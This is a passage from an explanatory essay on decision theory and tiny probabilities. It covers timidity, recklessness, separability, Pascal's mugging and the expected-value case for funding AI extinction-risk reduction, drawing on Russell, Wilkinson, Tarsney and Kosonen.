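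Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, raises a problem for each approach. A ceiling on value, combined with the view that an outcome's value is a sum over lives, can lead people to prefer prospects that are better for no one and worse for some. People who discount small probabilities are open to money pumps.

### The distant galaxy

Timidity also makes choices depend on things that nobody can affect. Beckstead and Thomas compare three prospects, where the entries are numbers of good lives:

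| Prospect | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | n | 0 | 0 |
| B | n | n | 0 |
| C | n + N | 0 | 0 |

Let N be a trillion times n, and let q be less than a trillionth of p. In total, B gives n lives with probability p + q, and C gives vastly more lives with the slightly lower probability p. A theory that is timid about lives implies that, for some such numbers, C is no better than B.

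Suppose that the n lives in the first column are in another galaxy, and that nothing anyone does here affects whether they exist. A is what happens if people here create no lives. Choosing B creates n lives with probability q, while C creates N lives with probability p. C is therefore more than a trillion times as likely as B to create lives, and would create a trillion times as many, but the timid theory still ranks it no higher than B.

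For example, let the utility of n lives be n/(n + 100), with n = 10^15, p = 1/2 and q equal to half of a trillionth, which is just at the limit. If the other galaxy is certain to be empty, C's expected utility is about a trillion times B's. If the galaxy may contain 10^15 lives, as in the table, C adds at most 5 × 10^-14 to the expected utility of doing nothing, while B adds about 5 × 10^-13. The possibility of those distant lives therefore makes B about ten times as valuable as C.

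A timid person could give distant lives less weight, but the case is nearly as odd if the unaffected lives are nearby. They could instead evaluate only the difference their own choice makes, but that has other problems. A better defence is that B insures against an empty universe. In the table, B creates its lives only when the other galaxy is empty, while C succeeds only when that galaxy is full. This makes the preference for B easier to understand, but it is still strange to give up so much for so little insurance.

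A ceiling on value can even favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia with good records of an equally happy past. Its historians cannot quite rule out a conspiracy theory that an earlier generation faked the records to hide a terrible history. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are accurate. Another would benefit only a few people by a similar amount, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the records are accurate, the world is already so close to the ceiling that helping everyone adds almost nothing. The second policy could therefore be better, even though it will almost certainly help no one.

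### Separability against itself

The galaxy case relies on separability, and Russell proves that a version of this principle, together with stochastic dominance, leads to recklessness. According to stochastic dominance, option A is better than option B if A's outcomes have the same probabilities as those of some option that would turn out better than B in every state. A common version requires only that A be at least as likely as B to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach some level.

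A small case shows how the proof works. Compare one life for sure with a 0.1 chance of 11 lives, and add some distant lives that neither option affects:

| Probability | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | … | 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant lives | 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 10 |
| Safe option plus distant lives | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 11 |
| Long shot plus distant lives | 11 | 1 | 2 | … | 10 |

Both options guarantee at least one life in total, but the long shot is more likely to reach any given total from 2 to 11. Its chance of at least two lives is 0.91 instead of 0.9, and its chance of 11 is 0.1 instead of 0.09. By stochastic dominance, the long shot is better when the distant lives are included. By separability, it must also be better without them. The same construction works for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion and one lives, so the argument leads to recklessness. But it also rules out mild caution,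 such as preferring one life for sure to a 0.1 chance of 11.

Separability is too strong if it applies to every prospect. Russell shows this using a result that Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane first proved and Zachary Goodsell applied to population ethics. Let W be the St Petersburg lottery in which coin tosses determine how many lives are created. Two other lotteries, X and Y, depend on the same coin and on a "bonus" coin. The columns give the bonus coin's result and the toss on which the main coin first lands heads, and the pattern continues for later tosses.

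| Lives | Heads, 1 | Heads, 2 | Heads, 3 | Tails, 1 | Tails, 2 | Tails, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| W + W | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X gives one life with probability 1/2, three with probability 1/4, seven with probability 1/8 and so on. Each outcome is one life fewer than W gives with the same probability, so W is better than X by stochastic dominance. W is better than Y for the same reason. If there is one copy of W here and another in a distant galaxy, then by separability, replacing the local copy with X makes things worse, and replacing the distant copy with Y makes them worse again. Yet X and Y together produce exactly as many lives as the two copies of W, however the coins land.

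If only the number of lives matters, separability and stochastic dominance cannot both be true. This contradiction refutes a premise that people had used to argue for recklessness, so *Why I'm a Fanatic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is too quick to dismiss such results as mathematical weirdness that troubles many views equally.

One repair is to limit separability to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. This restricted principle is consistent with stochastic dominance and is enough for both the galaxy case and the small case above. Russell doubts that anyone can justify it without also justifying the full principle. If distant events are irrelevant because nobody can affect them, it should not matter how many possible outcomes they had. Wilkinson agrees in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, and points out that the restricted principle would still allow a choice today to depend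 on whether Queen Nefertiti once played the St Petersburg game.

Another repair keeps full separability but denies that only the total number of lives matters. Russell describes a theory that adds one bounded utility for the nearby part of the universe to another for the distant part. This theory is timid about lives in each part, but it ranks C above B in the galaxy case because the distant lives add the same amount whichever option one chooses. Its drawback is that it makes location matter, since once the utility of the distant part is close to its upper bound, no number of extra happy lives there can make up for a large loss here.

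Russell also proves that, under modest further assumptions, full separability and stochastic dominance rule out recklessness. Separability, which seemed to count against timidity, therefore supports it when applied in full. This considerably weakens the galaxy case as an argument for recklessness, though a theory with a single ceiling still implies the strange verdict about B and C.

### Unknown history

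Wilkinson's argument in *In defence of fanaticism* uses the distant past instead of a distant galaxy. Philosophers have long objected to the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average wellbeing, because on that view the value of having a child today depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. To avoid a similar objection, a theory of risk should rank options the same way whatever known amount of past value is added equally to every possible outcome.

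A timid theory can satisfy this condition for happy lives, but Russell shows that it becomes reckless about unhappy lives if it satisfies the condition for them too. Suppose n happy lives have a utility of −2^−n, which rises towards a ceiling of zero. Adding a happy life to every outcome halves all the utilities, so the ranking stays the same. For the condition to hold everywhere, the same formula must apply to unhappy lives, which count as negative values of n. One unhappy life then has a utility of −2, and 40 have a utility of about minus a trillion. A one-in-a-trillion chance of 40 unhappy lives is therefore worse than one unhappy life for sure.

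Wilkinson then considers unknown facts about the past. Suppose a safe option saves one life, and a risky option has a one-in-1,000 chance of saving a vast number. If the risky option is no better on its own, the condition about known facts implies that it is no better after adding any particular history, but it can be better when the history is uncertain.

For any target total value of the world, the safe option makes the difference only if the past falls short by no more than one life. The risky option, if it pays off, can make up a far larger shortfall. If the probability distribution over the past's value is spread out enough, with real chances of very good and very bad histories, the past is more than 1,000 times as likely to fall within this larger range of shortfalls as within one life of the target. The risky option is then more likely than the safe one to reach any given target, so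 it is better by stochastic dominance.

Wilkinson imagines that the unknown history belongs to the Indus Valley civilisation, which archaeologists know less about than Egypt. A timid person would have to prefer the risky option now, even though they know that after years of research they would deny that it is better, whatever they found. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than recklessness.

Russell replies that reckless people are prone to the same kind of reversal. Lin made her pointless trip across town because she preferred the stranger's ticket to her own, though she would have preferred her own whatever she learned about the stranger's. The principle that an option cannot be better if it would be no better whatever one learned therefore rules out recklessness too, so Wilkinson cannot use it to defend recklessness.

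In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson answers Russell and Goodsell by restricting separability differently. His version covers only background events that are probabilistically independent of the options, meaning that learning how an option turned out would give no information about the background. It does not apply to W, X and Y, whose results depend on the same coins, or to the original galaxy case, where C succeeds exactly when the other galaxy is full. But a gamble today is independent of what happened in the Indus Valley, so the argument from unknown history still works. Wilkinson knows of no contradiction between this principle, stochastic dominance and recklessness, but he does not prove that they are consistent.

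He also gives a reason to accept this version without the full one. Whatever the archaeologists find, the person faces the same two options, with the same amount added to every payoff. If one option is better in every such case, it should be better overall. This reasoning does not apply to Lin's choice between two St Petersburg tickets, because learning what one ticket paid leaves a choice between a fixed prize and a gamble, not the original pair with an amount added. Nor will it persuade someone with a single ceiling on utility, because for that person adding the same amount to every payoff can change which option is better.

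The new principle implies much more than recklessness. Together with stochastic dominance, it requires people to choose the option with the higher expected value whenever finite expected values differ. For example, saving 1,000 lives for sure would be worse than an even chance of saving 2,001. Wilkinson accepts this result. Anyone who thinks a rescuer may reasonably take the sure thing has a reason to reject his principle that has nothing to do with tiny probabilities.

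Even without separability, stochastic dominance may in practice favour gambles with a tiny chance of success. Christian Tarsney argues that people should be very uncertain how much value the universe contains, because they do not know how many inhabited planets there are. If that uncertainty is spread widely enough and people care about the total value of the universe, stochastic dominance alone favours many gambles with a chance of success as low as one in a billion. A timid person who accepts stochastic dominance would have to take those gambles too.

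## Pascal's mugging and extinction risk from AI: where the paradox applies

Beckstead and Thomas's examples involve tickets, raffles and distant galaxies, not AI. Russell says that people already face choices of this kind, since money that could prevent thousands of cases of malaria could instead very slightly reduce the risk of an extreme catastrophe from AI, climate change or a pandemic. In a talk about the paper, Thomas said that recklessness is especially favourable to longtermism, which is roughly the view that the most important effects of our actions are those on the far future, but that longtermism may well be true without recklessness. Whether it is depends on how small the relevant probabilities are and what they are probabilities of.

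The best-known warning against acting on tiny probabilities is Pascal's mugging. It grew out of informal discussions among Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in 2009. As Kosonen retells it, a stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion extra happy days in the Seventh Dimension. Pascal is almost certain the stranger is lying. But if he puts the chance that the promise is true at one in 10 quadrillion, the offer is worth 100 extra happy days on average, a bargain at ten livres. If he puts the chance lower, the stranger can promise enough extra days to make up for it.

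Pascal could try to dismiss the promise by giving it a probability of exactly zero. But on the usual account of learning from evidence, nothing can raise a probability of zero, so he would have to keep calling the promise impossible even after visiting the Seventh Dimension.

A reckless theory implies that, at any fixed positive probability, some promise is worth the money. The mugger may still be unable to find one, because Pascal's doubts may grow with the promise. If each tenfold increase in the number of days makes the story at least ten times less believable, raising the offer does not increase its expected value. A timid theory can permit Pascal to keep his money, but if it caps utility at a high enough level, he should still pay. Someone who rejects transitivity can agree that each slightly less credible but far larger promise is better than the one before, and still prefer ten livres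 to the last promise.

Balfour's version of the story, which Kosonen also retells, is closer to real arguments about extinction. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. The stranger adds that the brewery that makes a certain ale is developing vaccines but needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying the stranger a pint of that ale.

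### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom gave a serious argument with a similar structure in 2013. Tarsney (2023) quotes it in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* as an example of reasoning that many people will find fanatical. Bostrom estimates that an interstellar civilisation could support the equivalent of at least 10^52 human lives in digital form, and gives this estimate a 1 percent chance of being correct. Existential risk covers human extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom concludes that lowering this risk by just a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be as valuable as saving a billion lives a hundred billion times over.

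These figures are inconsistent. A 1 percent chance of 10^52 lives is 10^50 expected lives. The reduction in risk is 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2, or 10^-20. Multiplying the two gives 10^30 lives, but a hundred billion times a billion is only 10^20. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum post *help me understand this expected value calculation* found the same discrepancy.

Because of the slip, Bostrom understates his case by a factor of ten billion. With his inputs, a reduction of only 10^-30 would be worth the 10^20 lives he states. Kowalczyk points out that Bostrom does not necessarily endorse the conclusion of a similar calculation about humanity's future on Earth.

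### Tiny probabilities and tiny changes in probability

The mugger's promise is almost certainly false. Humanity's survival, by contrast, has a probability that is not close to 0 or 1, and a donor can change that probability slightly at most. Tarsney illustrates the difference with two choices. Here ε, the small quantity in his tables, is one in a million, and the entries are amounts of value.

| First choice | Probability 0.999998 | Probability 0.000002 |
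|---|---|---|
| Sure gain | 1 | 1 |
| Long shot | 0 | 1,000,000 |

| Second choice | Probability 0.499999 | Probability 0.500001 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain | 1,000,001 | 1 |
| Better odds | 0 | 1,000,000 |

In both choices, giving up a sure gain of 1 adds two in a million to the probability of gaining a million. This raises the expected value from 1 to 2 in the first choice and from 500,000 to 500,001 in the second. But no outcome in the second choice is improbable, so a rule that ignores improbable outcomes would not exclude any of them. Tail discounting with a threshold of one in 100,000 favors the sure gain in the first choice and the better odds in the second.

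Tarsney thinks that anyone who finds the long shot fanatical will feel the same about the better odds, and that most real choices resemble the second table. One vote slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning. Likewise, humanity may avoid disaster even without a given donation to AI safety.

Published estimates support this description of AI risk. Among those that Kosonen collects, Ord's from 2020 puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years at one in ten. In a survey of AI experts published in 2018, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 percent, with no time limit. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), use at least 0.1 percent over the next century as a very conservative figure. These are judgements rather than measurements, and they predate the AI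 systems now in use. Even the lowest is far larger than the chance that the mugger is honest.

People who dislike long shots might want a rule that covers both tables. It would say that some sure improvement is always better than a sufficiently small shift in probability, whatever the outcomes and however likely they already are. Tarsney proves that this rule conflicts with three principles:

- *Acyclicity*: preferences do not run in a circle.
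- *Minimal dominance*: a better outcome for sure is preferable to a worse one for sure.
- *No best or worst outcome*: any outcome could be at least a little better or a little worse.

To see why, suppose that the rule ranks one extra life for sure above any probability shift of 1/4 or less. A fair four-sided die determines how many lives each option saves:

| Option | Die shows 1 | Die shows 2 | Die shows 3 | Die shows 4 |
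|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each step down the table adds one life to every column and then takes five lives away from one column. Under the rule, every step is an improvement, because a sure extra life counts for more than a 1/4 chance of five lives. Yet together the steps lead from five lives for certain to four for certain. If the rule applied only to shifts of one in a million or less, the die would need a million sides and the sequence would take about a million steps, but the result would be the same.

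Bounded utility and tail discounting can satisfy all three principles, so neither can follow the rule in every case. Tarsney describes a theory that does follow it, in which the better option is the one that does better at almost every percentile. Under that theory, each option in the table is better than the one above it, which leads to the circle.

He advises people who dislike long shots to leave some options unranked. Someone might start with only one preference among the five, for A over E. They may then choose B over A, C over B, and D over C, as long as they treat each choice as settling a preference. When offered E, they keep D, because they already rank D at least as high as A, and A above E. They can act like an opponent of long shots for most of the sequence and still avoid the sure loss.

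A theory that leaves such options unranked does not escape the trilemma. It is still timid, because timidity requires only that the larger payoff not count as better. But having no preference is easier to defend than saying that the smaller payoff is better.

### One donation under different theories

Suppose a donor can either save one life for certain or slightly reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction this century, which starts at 10 percent. Lowering that probability by 10^-9 would save an average of 8 lives among the 8 billion people now alive, so it has the higher expected value even if future people do not count. Lowering it by 10^-15 would save an average of only 0.000008 of a life among the living, so the case for it depends on how many people would live in the future. Suppose survival would lead to 10^16 future lives, roughly the total if the population stayed at 11 billion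 for 70 million years. The smaller reduction is then worth 10 lives on average.

| Theory | Risk reduction of 10^-9 | Risk reduction of 10^-15 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, living people only | Reduce the risk | Save one life |
| Expected value, with 10^16 future lives | Reduce the risk | Reduce the risk |
| Bounded utility, with 10^16 future lives | Reduce the risk | Save one life |
| Tail discounting, with 10^16 future lives | Reduce the risk | Reduce the risk |
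| Difference-making discounting, threshold of one in 10,000 | Save one life | Save one life |

The bounded utility is n/(n + 10^10), where n is the number of lives, counted as zero if humanity dies out and 10^16 if it survives. One more life adds about 10^-10 to utility if humanity dies out, but only about 10^-22 if it survives, because utility is already close to its upper bound. With a 10 percent risk of extinction, saving a life therefore adds about 10^-11 to expected utility. This is less than the 10^-9 added by the larger risk reduction but more than the 10^-15 added by the smaller one.

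If the starting risk were one in a million, however, saving a life would add only about 10^-16, and even the smaller risk reduction would be better. Tarsney argues more generally that people with bounded utilities may be very keen to reduce extinction risk when they think it is already low and expect a very good future if humanity survives. A ceiling on utility therefore does not always stop people from acting on tiny changes in probability.

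Tail discounting agrees with expected value because neither extinction nor survival is an extreme outcome with a negligible probability. Kosonen argues that this could hold even if extinction were very unlikely. A future full of suffering might be worse than extinction, and a flourishing one would be better. If both futures have a reasonable chance, extinction falls somewhere in the middle of the range of outcomes, where tail discounting counts it.

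Under *difference-making discounting*, a donor ignores tiny probabilities that their own choice makes an enormous difference. The donor considers three possibilities: AI causes extinction whatever they do, their donation prevents extinction, or humanity survives whatever they do. Only the second gives them a reason to reduce the risk, and its probability is 10^-9 or 10^-15, depending on the reduction. The donor ignores both probabilities under Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000 but counts both under Monton's threshold of one in two quadrillion.

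This version of discounting best captures the complaint that a donor will almost certainly achieve nothing, but it has serious problems. Tarsney objects that what matters is how well things turn out, not how much difference one person makes. He also notes that if history is very sensitive to small events, every choice may have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one. The chance of making a difference would then be large, so this kind of discounting would not apply.

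Kosonen shows that one natural version of the theory, which groups possibilities by how much value is at stake, can also rank one option above another that is never worse and sometimes better. Suppose the threshold is just above 2 percent and humanity will last another billion years if nobody acts. One space programme has a 3 percent chance of extending this to two billion years and a 2 percent chance of extending it to five billion. A second programme has the same results, except that in half the cases where the first gives five billion years, it gives only two billion. In both programmes, the chance of five billion years is below the threshold, so the theory ignores it. That leaves about 1.03 billion expected years for the first programme and 1.04 billion for the second, so the worse programme ranks higher.

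### Many donors acting together

Difference-making discounting also does badly when many people follow it. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it and a small cost to fire. If enough of them fire, one will almost certainly succeed. But if every operator ignores their tiny chance of making a difference, nobody fires and the asteroid hits.

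To avoid this, the operators could consider the probability that they succeed as a group. Kosonen applies the same idea to AI, using figures from Greaves and MacAskill, who find it plausible that spending $1 billion on AI safety would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by at least 1 percent of its current level. If that risk is 0.1 percent, the $1 billion lowers it by one in 100,000, while a $10,000 donation lowers it by one in 10 billion. The group's chance of success is then above Condorcet's threshold of one in 144,768 but below Buffon's. If the risk is 5 percent, as in the expert survey, the group's chance is one in 2,000, which is above both thresholds.

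If a million people pay Pascal's mugger, the chance that he keeps his promises is no higher than if one person does, because he either has magical powers or he does not. Efforts to prevent extinction differ in an important way, since separate contributions can add up.

It is less clear why an individual should care about the group's chance. A reader of a forum summary of Kosonen's chapter objects that a donor cannot choose what everyone else does, so a person who cares only about welfare should compare the options they actually have. Kosonen considers several answers. Rule-consequentialists follow the rules that would have the best results if people accepted them, and "help prevent extinction" is presumably one of those rules. Under evidential decision theory, the value of an act depends partly on what the act is evidence for, so a donation may count for more if it suggests that similar people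 will donate too. The reader doubts that such evidence matters much unless it also covers similar agents across a vast multiverse.

Considering the group's chance also makes a donor's choice depend on whether strangers face the same choice, which violates separability. Kosonen does not claim to settle these problems. She argues that if people should consider the group's chance, discounting does not undermine longtermism, and if they should not, the asteroid case makes discounting implausible. The second claim is weaker because someone may deny that a theory has to work well when everyone follows it.

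### How much the case depends on the future

Kosonen compares three ways to spend $10,000 on preventing extinction with giving the same amount to the Against Malaria Foundation, which would save about 2.5 lives. She assumes a population of 11 billion people who each live 80 years.

| Use of $10,000 | Reduction in risk over 100 years | Future lives needed to match malaria prevention | Expected human survival needed |
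|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |

On these figures, the case for AI safety does not depend on space settlement or digital minds, so a tail discounter who ignores both as too unlikely could still accept it. It may not even depend on counting future people. Reducing extinction risk by one in 10 billion saves an average of 0.8 lives among the 8 billion people alive now, about a third as many as the malaria donation. But if the risk were 5 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the same proportional reduction would save an average of 40.

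Kosonen, citing Greaves and MacAskill, says that reliance on tiny probabilities may be one of the most plausible ways for the argument for longtermism to fail. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI suggest that this objection is much stronger against Bostrom's probability of 10^-20 than against a society deciding whether to spend a billion dollars on reducing AI risk.

David Thorstad objects to how such arguments estimate the size of the future. Kosonen describes a simple model that Thorstad discusses, in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. In this model, removing a fraction of this century's risk is worth that fraction of one century's value, however long humanity might last. Eliminating this century's risk entirely would be worth just one more century, or about 14 billion lives on Kosonen's assumptions.

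High risk makes this problem worse for longtermists, because humanity will then probably not last long enough to have a vast future. If the total risk stays at one in six per century, Ord's estimate for this century, the $10,000 donation to AI safety is worth about 8 lives. That is still more than 2.5 lives, but it is not astronomical. For the value to be astronomical, the risk must fall sharply after a dangerous period and stay low, and Thorstad argues that it probably will not.

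Even if the basic argument succeeds, it may justify less than its supporters hope. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive form, and leave open which is more plausible.

Estimates of what money can achieve are also uncertain, and Kowalczyk's point about small errors in tiny probabilities applies to them. In the illustrative example, suppose the estimated risk reduction of 10^-15 could be wrong by 2 × 10^-15 in either direction. With 10^16 future lives at stake, the donation could be worth anything from 30 lives saved to 10 lives lost. An error of that size would hardly affect the case for a reduction of 10^-9, but larger estimates can have larger errors. A donor who cannot tell whether a project will make dangerous AI more or less likely does not know whether to fund it, however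 many lives are at stake.
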